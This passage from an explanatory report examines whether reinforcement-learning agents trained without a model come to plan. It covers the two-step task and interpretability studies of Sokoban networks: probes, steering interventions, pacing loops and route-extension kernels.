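People used both model-free and model-based strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their choice, as reinforcement predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with purely model-free learning.

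### Habits that produce the same pattern

In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task. They used model-free reinforcement learning over many episodes and gave the network its previous action and reward as inputs. They then froze the weights for the test, so the network could learn only through its activations, which carried information from one trial to the next. This is meta-learning, in which a slow training process produces a system with a faster learning process of its own.

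The frozen network showed the model-based pattern in all eight training runs. Wang and colleagues also compared one trained network's reward prediction errors (the differences between the reward it expected and what it got) with those of standard algorithms. The errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free one.

Akam and colleagues had already shown that this choice pattern can arise without planning, so the pattern alone doesn't demonstrate that model-free training can produce a planner. They simulated several agents on a simplified task with 80–20 transitions and no second choice. One state gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

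One agent, "reward-as-cue", learned a fixed response to the last trial. It chose A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. These rules reproduce the whole model-based column of the table, yet the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. A second agent, "latent-state", used the history of wins and losses to estimate which state was currently the good one, then applied a fixed rule linking each possibility to a choice. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's even over several trials.

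Even the simplest model-free learner could seem to plan on this version of the task. When it already strongly favoured the better option, it was more likely to win after a common transition and also more likely to repeat its choice. The two were therefore correlated, even though the transition had no effect on what it learned. Akam and colleagues could remove this false sign of planning with a statistical correction, but the two more sophisticated habits still looked like planning after the correction.

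They suggested other remedies. Checking whether earlier trials affect choices separates a planner from the reward-as-cue agent, which responds only to the last trial. Fitting both models to large amounts of data can separate a planner from a latent-state agent. Reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*, would also make the fixed rules fail. The human results are less vulnerable to this problem because people typically know the task's structure in advance and do only about 200 trials, while an artificial network can practise for far longer.

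Wang and colleagues examined the influence of earlier trials and reported that the pattern ruled out an alternative model-free mechanism. This is good evidence against the reward-as-cue strategy, but not against the latent-state strategy, which also draws on several trials. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the approach that used 75–25 transitions, was more cautious. It noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task could produce the same behaviour, and added, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

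Later work supports that suspicion. In the conference abstract *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) reported training similar networks and examining their activations. Model-based and latent-state algorithms both fitted the networks' behaviour well overall, but only the latent-state ones matched their choice probabilities trial by trial. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state representation. On this evidence, the best-known example of model-based behaviour from model-free training is probably a well-trained habit.

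Researchers have drawn similar conclusions about language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) inferred from the model's choices in the two-step task that it relied on "a deliberate model-based approach". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines the language model Centaur, holds that solving the task requires using an internal representation of the transitions to evaluate the first choice. That claim seems too strong, because the latent-state agent has the usual transitions built into its fixed rule but doesn't use them to predict where an action leads. Akam and colleagues are willing to call the agent's representation a form of world model, and they see model-free and model-based learning as ends of a spectrum, but they distinguish this representation from a model that predicts the next state.

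### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Behavioural tests can rule out any habit that predicts different behaviour from planning. New Sokoban levels rule out a memorised table, and devaluation rules out stored payoffs. But researchers can only test the habits they have thought of. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to animals' choices in three tasks, including the two-step task. The networks predicted the choices better than over 30 standard models, including model-based ones. So the best-fitting model in a comparison may still be wrong. Failing a behavioural test also doesn't prove that an agent isn't planning, because an agent that plans over whole sequences of actions can look model-free, as Akam and colleagues note.

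Comparing decoding results with a baseline probe can show that a network's future actions are easier to read from its activations than from the raw input. But a habit can produce the same result. In the small Sokoban room, a network that has just learned to avoid pushing boxes into corners will always take the box up first. A probe trained on its games might learn to predict this move from activations that only encode where the walls are. A failed probe is weak evidence against planning, since the network could store a plan in a form that the probe can't read.

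Intervention can show that the network uses the decoded information, but researchers have to choose the strength of the change carefully. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong changes could make their agent act at random, while weak ones could have no effect. Even a successful intervention does not show where the plan came from, because an agent that remembered a route could respond in the same way as one that chose it by comparing alternatives. To test whether the agent evaluates its plans, researchers would have to change a predicted consequence instead. For example, they could make the network represent a square as blocked and see whether it drops the routes through that square.

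The most informative evidence is an account of the network's algorithm that traces how its weights turn one set of activations into the next. Such an account could show whether the network generates several plans and compares them or improves only one. It could also show, without relying on small differences in behaviour, whether the network looks ahead or follows a latent-state rule. But these accounts take a lot of work to produce, and one that covers only part of a network, or only one kind of input, may miss a different process in other parts or on other inputs.

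Even a complete account would leave some disputes about definitions. The network that performs value iteration in the corridor compares the results of moving left and right at every cell but never lists alternative routes to the goal. Whether those comparisons count as evaluating partial plans depends on how one interprets the definition of search.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

The best argument for defining planning by behaviour is that foresight makes planning useful, or dangerous. An agent that reliably avoids irreversible mistakes in unfamiliar situations has the ability people care about, whatever its activations look like. A behavioural definition also applies to animals and to systems whose weights nobody outside a company can inspect, and it doesn't assume that artificial planning must resemble known algorithms. Researchers made a similar assumption when they defined planning as requiring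 an explicit model, and they could repeat the mistake today by probing only for plans in the forms they expect.

The case for a mechanistic definition is that no one can test an agent in every situation, and its behavior in untested situations depends on how it works. The planner and the latent-state agent make almost the same choices until the transitions reverse. A planner that keeps learning the transitions can then adapt, while the latent-state agent follows its fixed rule and chooses wrongly. Knowing the mechanism could also let researchers read a plan before the agent carries it out. Taufeeque and colleagues add that understanding how networks plan and represent their objectives could help detect systems that have learned the wrong goal.

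The behavioural definition is reasonable for measuring what an agent can do, but behaviour alone cannot confirm Ngo's prediction, which is about a system's internal cognition. For example, the two-step networks passed a widely used test for planning, yet seemed on closer inspection to be doing something else.

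## Do Sokoban agents trained without a model form plans and act on them?

Guez et al. showed that the DRC behaves much like a planner in Sokoban. To examine the computation behind this behaviour, Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. later trained their own DRCs, decoded the routes the networks seemed to be planning, and changed those routes to see whether the agents would follow the new ones.

### How the DRC works

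DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it learns to erase, write to and read from. A ConvLSTM lays this memory out as a grid and updates it with convolutions. In the Sokoban networks, each position in the grid corresponds to one square of the board and receives information from the positions around it.

At each time step *t*, an encoder made of convolutional layers turns the observed board into a grid of features, i_t. A stack of D ConvLSTM layers then processes these features. Layer *d* has a memory c_d and an output h_d, which it updates as follows:

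c_d ← keep ⊙ c_d + write ⊙ tanh(u)

h_d ← read ⊙ tanh(c_d)

Here u is new content that the layer could store, and tanh squeezes each number into the range −1 to 1. "Keep", "write" and "read" are grids of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory survives, how much new content enters, and how much the layer passes on. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The layer computes u and the three controls from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below.

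One pass up the stack is called a tick. The network performs N ticks before every action, using the same weights and the same observation each time. If *s* stands for all the memories and outputs together, and *f* for one tick, then

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with *f* applied N times.

After the last tick, a small fully connected network turns the top layer's output and the encoded board into action probabilities and an estimate of the return. The state s_t carries over to the next time step, so an unfinished calculation can continue after the agent moves.

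Most of the experiments use DRC(3,3), which updates each of its three layers once per tick for three ticks, making nine layer updates per action. Each convolution reaches one square in every direction, so nine updates can carry information across the board but not along a long, winding route. Every layer also receives the average and maximum of its activations over the whole board, which gives information a shortcut. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up performing just as well.

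### More boxes and more time

Guez and colleagues took their basic "unfiltered" levels straight from a level generator. DRC(3,3), trained on 900,000 of these levels, achieved the 99 per cent success rate mentioned earlier. After the same number of training steps, a ResNet, a deep image-processing network with no memory between steps, solved 96 per cent. An imagination-augmented agent (I2A), which uses an explicit learned model to simulate 15 steps ahead, solved 84 per cent, though its designers had reported 90 per cent under somewhat different training. A network evidently doesn't need a separate simulator to do well at Sokoban. But because the ResNet came close without any memory, a high score on these levels doesn't show that a network develops a plan from one step to the next.

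Two other tests examined generalisation. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had practised. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network therefore overfitted less, the opposite of what classical theory would suggest. Guez and colleagues also tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with seven. The success rate fell by 3.5 per cent for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 per cent for DRC(1,1), compared with the 34 per cent loss earlier work reported for I2A. However, good local rules might also carry over to new levels and extra boxes without any planning.

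The test with extra time is harder to explain with such rules. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. With these extra steps, the DRC solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without the grid layout didn't improve. The medium set contains levels that a DRC(1,1) had failed ten times when its memory was wiped at every step, so it is weighted towards puzzles where an immediate response fails.

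The network falls short of an exhaustive planner on the hardest levels. A DRC with nine layers and one tick, trained on medium levels, solved 80 per cent of the hard set in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, an explicit search algorithm guided by a small DRC's policy, solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

### Reading a route square by square

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues had to guess what form it would take. Because a push affects only neighbouring squares, they guessed that the network would store its plan in pieces, one for each square, and they tested two concepts:

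- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts have a fifth value, "never", for squares where the event won't happen again in the level. In the small room described earlier, the six-move solution (down, right, up, left, up, right) gives the open squares these labels at the start:

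| Square | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Up | Never |
| Top middle | Right | Right |
| Top right (target) | Never | Never |
| Centre left (agent) | Left | Never |
| Centre (box) | Up | Up |
| Centre right | Never | Never |
| Bottom left | Down | Never |
| Bottom middle | Right | Never |

The box column gives the box's whole route, up and then right. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after watching it finish the level. A probe that predicts them at the start is therefore predicting the agent's later behaviour.

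For each square, the simplest probe received only the 32 memory values that one layer stores at the matching position. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, too few to work out a route for itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on another 1,000, and gave baseline probes the same squares of the raw board. They scored each probe by its macro F1. An F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it gives a particular answer with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Taking the average over the five answers prevents a probe from scoring well just by saying "never", the correct answer for most squares. Their scores for the separate answers give these averages, using the best layer of the network in each case:

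| Concept and probe input | Raw board | Network's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent approach, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box push, one square | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Box push, three-by-three patch | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input doubled the baseline scores but hardly improved the scores of the probes that read the network. Each position in the network's memory already held its own piece of the route. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the memory at one position can contain information from the whole board, while the baseline gets only one square or a small patch. The probes show that the network has computed something about each square's future that isn't visible nearby.

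Taken together, the arrows predicted for all the squares tended to form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and sometimes formed a complete solution early in the level. The box routes contained fewer mistakes than the agent's own paths, where most mistakes were in how the agent would walk between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and then fills in the agent's movements.

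### Routes that improve and routes that change

If the decoded routes are plans the agent is still forming, they should improve while it waits. In each of 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded its routes after each tick. The predictions of where the agent and the boxes would go improved over those ticks in all three layers.

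They also built levels that become unsolvable if the agent acts too soon. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three thinking steps to solve that many. In the decoded examples with the longest corridors, the agent's path at first included the push that blocks the corridor. The path from the far end then grew back towards the entrance, and when it got there, the agent's next move changed to pushing the first box out of the way. The delay resembles the one in the five-cell corridor, where the goal's value took several sweeps to reach the first cell.

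These changes are evidence that the network evaluates the routes it forms. Bush and colleagues also altered the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the route disappeared over the next few steps and the network formed another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five examples they show and kept the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. They illustrate all of this on handmade levels and give no success rate over a large sample. A new wall also changes the network's input, so the response shows that the routes depend on what is feasible, but not how the network judges feasibility.

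### Making the agent take the long way

The next question is whether the decoded routes affect what the agent does. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to succeed. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by either of two paths. In the other, it could push a box to a target by either of two routes. Normally, it took the short way. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by changing its memory with the vectors that the probes had learned:

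g′ = g + w_k.

Here g is the memory at one square and w_k is the vector the probe uses to detect answer *k*, so adding w_k to g raises the probe's score for *k* at that square. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short way. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way, until the agent had made that move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long way. For each type, they made 25 levels and used each in eight orientations, giving 200 levels. As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

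| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **2** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **3** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, and the routes decoded afterwards changed to match the new behaviour. The random results varied widely between vectors, with standard deviations as high as 38 percentage points. Some random vectors may have turned the agent away from the short route just by disturbing the squares along it. The contrast is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

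Disturbance is a less plausible explanation when an intervention makes the agent play better. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with the corridor trap, which the agent solved only when it had extra time to think. They then added the vector for stepping into the corridor, the vector for pushing the first box aside, or both. With these changes, the agent could solve levels without the extra time. The effect depended on which layer they changed. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step was highly successful, but the vector for the box was no better than a random one.

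They also compared how the decoded plans and planning-like behaviour developed during training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many extra medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. The copies whose routes were easier to decode also gained more from the thinking steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, but it fits the idea that the network uses extra time to work on these routes.

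### Why the effects are weaker on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and studied it on the hard levels. Their probes read 192 activations per square across all three layers. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long.

Their intervention changes the activations *h* only as much as necessary. If *p* is the probe's vector for the desired direction, the new activations are

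h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

This raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α, unless it is already higher. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero. They tested this on 24,000 cases from hard levels. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases when they changed the box direction, and in 7.1 per cent when they changed the agent direction.

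These figures are far below those of Bush and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. In the handmade levels, the long route always worked, and the intervention blocked the short route on several squares at every step. On the hard levels, the intervention changed only the square currently occupied by the box or the agent, and the new direction could make the level unsolvable. The network often didn't follow such changes. For example, it didn't push a box against a wall if the box would have to come away from the wall later.

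To allow for this, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them changed the box's movement without an obvious deadlock. This "best-case" figure was 82.5 per cent, close to the best result for box routes in the handmade levels, but it is generous because each intervention had three chances to work. The resistance might mean that the network checks the consequences of a proposed push. But the researchers also suggest that the rest of the board still encoded the old plan, and that the contradiction made the network malfunction.

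The reversal for the agent's own path is more surprising. The path was the easiest thing to change in the handmade levels and among the hardest in the standard ones, where even the best-case figure was 20.7 per cent. In the handmade levels, the boxes were all in one area, so the plan for the boxes didn't determine which path the agent took to reach them. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to go. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from a few simple levels that the network follows its box directions when it can and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance. One of those levels had two equally good paths, and the agent walked three steps to the right, returned and went left. Changing the agent directions at the first step was enough to commit it to either path. Bush and colleagues also found that their changes to the agent's path worked much less well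 when they stopped marking the short way as "never". The hard-level intervention didn't mark any whole path in this way.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on "simple toy-levels". That description fits the levels used for the interventions, but Bush and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy on standard unfiltered levels. The two studies' results are compatible. The decoded routes influence the agent in both studies, most reliably when it has another workable way to finish the level. Changing one square often isn't enough to override the rest of the plan.

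When the researchers stopped forcing a poor route on the agent, it usually found a better one and followed it. The network therefore keeps revising its plan during play.

### Walking in circles

Agents sometimes walk in a small loop at the start of a level and return to where they began without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that training rewards these loops because they give the network more ticks before an irreversible push. In their version of the game, each step deducts 0.1 points, so a four-step loop deducts 0.4, while finishing the level earns 10. Ignoring discounting, the loop raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

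Most of the 13,702 loops recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the decoded box plans were worse when loops began than at the same point in other episodes where the agent wasn't looping, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68 per cent. The plans also improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. An agent therefore tended to loop when its plan was poor, and the plan improved during the loop.

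That pattern alone could arise because unfinished plans have more room for improvement. Three experiments test the explanation more directly:

- **Time in advance.** Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early loops.
- **Waiting instead of walking.** When an agent was about to start a loop, the researchers held it still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.
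- **A cheaper way to wait.** The researchers trained new networks that could choose to do nothing, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points. When waiting was cheaper, the agents waited more, while the total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant.

The networks in the last experiment solved between 60 and 70 per cent of levels, so they differed in other respects too. Still, the three results together are strong evidence that most loops serve to gain time. Some are probably accidents, because a quarter of the early loops remained even when the agent had already had time to think.

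Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful", which may suggest too much. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering yes. They inferred that the network probably doesn't represent being in a loop. The agent could have learned to keep moving harmlessly whenever no push is ready, without representing that it needs time to think.

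Pacing also helps explain why forced thinking steps raise the success rate. Without thinking steps, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early in the levels that it failed with none but solved with six. But on medium levels, performance dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and in one level the agent succeeded with up to 16 but failed with 32.

### Other networks and larger boards

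Researchers have also found such routes in networks other than the DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRCs with one tick and with nine, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban. They also give preliminary probing results for a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a small maze game with ghosts. In Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, a probe predicted future box directions about as well as in the DRC, with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. The ResNet has no memory, so it cannot use thinking steps and must recalculate its route from scratch at every step. The route takes shape over its early and middle layers. This suggests that a network can work out a long route in one forward pass, but Taufeeque and colleagues only decoded the ResNet's routes and did not run the intervention tests they applied to the DRC.

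All these games use small grids, and the networks process them with convolutions that preserve the layout of the board. This makes a route easier for the network to store and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how well the DRC's method works beyond the boards it trained on. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final network, which selects the action, accepts only the original size of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls. The researchers replaced this final network with probes that read the next action at each square and a simple rule for combining their outputs, and left the convolutional layers unchanged. On levels from public collections, the modified network solved 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size, 38 of 203 that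 exceeded it in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that exceeded it in both. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training boards, and one needed 128 thinking steps. What the layers had learned therefore worked on some much larger puzzles, though it failed on most of them.

In a simpler test, the researchers built levels where the agent must push boxes through a series of zig-zag lanes, which makes the route long but straightforward. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the way. Value iteration could handle a longer corridor by running more sweeps, but extra thinking steps didn't get the DRC through the larger boards, so its method must differ in some way.

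The network can also fail on small boards. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it first routes two boxes to one target and then sends one of them elsewhere, but Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target indefinitely.

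## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and is that search?

Probes show the network's planned route after each tick, but not how the network revises it between ticks. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a trained DRC(3,3), the same network that Taufeeque's group had probed a year earlier. They worked out a large part of its procedure, and their account suggests why the network can't solve the larger zig-zag levels even with extra thinking time.

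### Where the network keeps its plan

Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 grids of numbers, with one number for every square of the board. Each grid is a channel, so the network has 96 channels in all. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and sorted them into groups. They then tested several of the groups by changing the activations to see whether they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing:

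| Channels | Number | What they represent | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box movement** | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| **Agent movement** | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| **Combined path** | 29 | Moves in two or more directions | – |
| **Next action, local** | 4 | Next action, marked at the agent's square | 98.9% |
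| **Next action, whole board** | 4 | Next action, marked on every square | 99.7% |
| **Objects** | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| **Unlabelled** | 21 | Unclear | – |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 "path channels". In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. A planned route is therefore a chain of neighbouring squares, each active in the channel for the direction that leads to the next. (Some channels mark a planned move with a negative number, but the description below treats planned moves as positive throughout.)

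A plan may use the same square twice. Suppose one box has to move right from a square, and another box has to move down from it later. The network stores moves for roughly the next 10 steps in short-term channels and those about 10 to 50 steps ahead in long-term channels. While "right" is active in a short-term channel, it suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, so the later move stays in a long-term channel. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

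The agent channels score low partly because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included pushes in the score. Their score is still far above the earlier agent probe's best-case 20.7 per cent. The box channels score 86.3 per cent, slightly above the box probe's 82.5, and the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", which seems too strong for the box probe.

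They also tested whether the network depends on the path channels to carry a plan from one step to the next. At each step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. This removed any information that had built up over several steps but kept what the network could compute in one. On medium-difficulty levels, doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to a random set of 37 path channels cut the rate by 41.3 per cent. Most of what the network remembers about its plan is therefore in the path channels, although the smaller drop shows that the other channels also carry something useful.

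### Growing a route from both ends

The encoder starts the plan. Its kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on nearby squares. This gives the network short pieces at both ends of each box's route before it has connected them.

Other kernels then lengthen the pieces. In the channel for pushing boxes right, a forward kernel copies activation from each square to the square on its right: if a box arrives there from the left, it can carry on. A backward kernel copies activation to the square on the left: a box that starts there can join the route with one push. Without the gates and the other channels, the calculation for one row of squares looks roughly like this:

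R_new(x) = R(x) + a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1).

R(x) is the activation for "push right from square x", and *a* and *b* are the forward and backward weights. Other kernels make turns, for example by passing activation from "right" at one square to "down" at the next. The weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so routes tend to continue in a line until something stops them.

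In an idealised corridor of five squares, with a box in the first and a target in the last, the encoder would mark pushes from squares 1 and 4. One round of extension would then add squares 2 and 3, completing the route. Value iteration needed four sweeps to carry information along a corridor of the same length because it started only from the goal.

The layers hold separate copies of the plan and pass activation to each other, so a route can grow by several squares before the agent acts. On one 20-by-20 board, the pieces of the route reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

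The box route also determines where the agent should go. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, and a kernel copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. The network then picks out the move at the agent's current square, spreads it over the whole board in the next-action channels, and passes it to the final layers that choose the action. When the new observation arrives, encoder kernels that detect the agent and the boxes in their new positions cancel the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

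### Choosing between two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick, the path channels contain pieces of both routes, and "down" and "right" have similar activations at the box's square. The extension kernels keep lengthening both routes. On the sixth tick, the activation for "down" at the box's square becomes stronger than the one for "right", and the route that starts with "right" then fades.

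The selection happens through kernels that connect the short-term channels to one another. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other directions at the same square. Suppose that two directions have activations D and R, that each multiplies itself by *w*, and that each subtracts *k* times its rival. After one round,

D_new − R_new = (w + k)(D − R)

D_new + R_new = (w − k)(D + R).

The trained network's weights average about 0.5 for *w* and 0.2 for *k*. Each tick multiplies the difference by 0.7 and the total by 0.3, so the difference more than doubles relative to the total, and a small lead soon becomes decisive. The real network also adds fresh input at every tick and squashes the results, which stops the winner from dying away too. If the directions start exactly level, the formula keeps them level, but in the trained network "down" strengthens itself more than "right" does,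 which breaks the tie.

To check this explanation, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, as predicted.

### Backing out of a dead end

The network also uses negative activations to stop routes at walls and to abandon routes that lead nowhere. Its output gate, which sets how much of its memory a layer passes on, can go down to −1, while a standard LSTM's stops at 0. The gate can therefore turn a positive value negative, and it does so at walls.

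The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. In one handmade level, a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. It goes straight because the weights for that direction are larger, then turns a corner further along and hits a wall. The wall's negative value spreads back along the route to the junction and weakens the choice to go straight. The turn at the junction then becomes active, and the route grows through it until it meets the part coming from the box.

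When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backing out. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in places where a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other effects of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding deadlocks.

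### Larger boards and other networks

The original network solves the dead-end level when the board is 20 by 20 squares but fails when the same layout is 30 or 40 squares wide. On the large boards, the activations fade as a route gets longer, and the route stops growing after about 10 to 15 squares. More ticks don't help if the signal dies out before it reaches the other end. This fading probably also explains the failures on large zig-zag levels.

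If so, strengthening the signal should help. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, having previously failed at 16 by 16, and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4. The appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that board, with chaotic activations elsewhere, so 1.2 is probably right.) This is good evidence that fading caused the failures, but it is not specific to the extension kernels, because the scaling affected every kernel that updates and maintains the hidden state. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

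Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four developed short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the pattern of directions suppressing one another. The original network had that pattern after 19 million of its two billion training steps. So the solution doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, though all five networks have the same architecture and learned the same game.

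The network is messier than this description suggests. The clear patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they show for one direction don't match the ideal. They cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan the network follows for no apparent reason. Some of the unlabelled channels seem to matter on harder levels, and the researchers loosely call them "heuristics".

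### The model inside the kernels

The extension kernels encode part of how moves change the board. The kernel that continues a "right" move has its large weight one square to the side, and the kernel for "down" has it one square below, so the weight's position matches the displacement the push would cause. The kernel from box channels to agent channels encodes where the agent must stand to push. The negative values at walls mark moves the rules forbid.

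The designers used convolutions, which connect neighbouring squares, and this surely made the problem easier. But nothing in the architecture links a particular channel to pushing right, or specifies that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right and not one square above. The network had to learn those links through training on reward.

A complete model of Sokoban would take a whole board and an action and give the next board. Nobody has found anything in the network that does this. The network has no unified representation of a future position and plans for each box separately, but a push changes what the other boxes can do, since it opens one square and blocks another. The long-term channels store the order of moves through a shared square, but they don't represent the whole board after the first box has moved.

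In the small room from the beginning of this report, pushing the box right and then up looks as good as pushing it up and then right if we consider only where the box can go. The first route fails only because of where the agent would have to stand, so a model of box movements alone would not rule out the trap. The network has kernels that relate a push to the agent's position, and some of its negative activations help prevent deadlocks, but the published account doesn't reduce these to a general rule about which pushes are possible.

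The paper originally claimed "a transition model and value function" in its title, but the version published in 2026, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, claims only "part of a learned transition model". The narrower claim is accurate, and it is enough to show that a network trained on reward alone can learn some of the dynamics of its environment and use them to plan.

### Does the network search?

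Bush and colleagues concluded that their DRC uses something like parallel bidirectional search. The routes they decoded grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and changed when they turned out to be blocked. Routes formed even when the researchers removed the agent from the board. This analysis, which they described as qualitative, relied on examples. The extension kernels now provide a mechanism for growth in both directions, and the spread of negative values provides one for abandoning blocked routes.

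In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. Their definition of search requires comparing several plans, which may be partial. They saw the network replace one route with another, but found no sign that it held two routes at the same time or compared their values.

They looked for values for competing plans by training probes to predict the network's own estimate of its return. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7 per cent of the variation in this estimate, probably by counting the squares on the agent's planned path. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41 and 79 per cent, and their outputs showed no pattern that looked like values for competing plans.

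The researchers also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that first explores positions with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The network did not reliably need more thinking steps on levels where A\* explored more positions. This is weak evidence against search in general because, as they acknowledged, a search that explored positions in a different order would also fail to match A\*.

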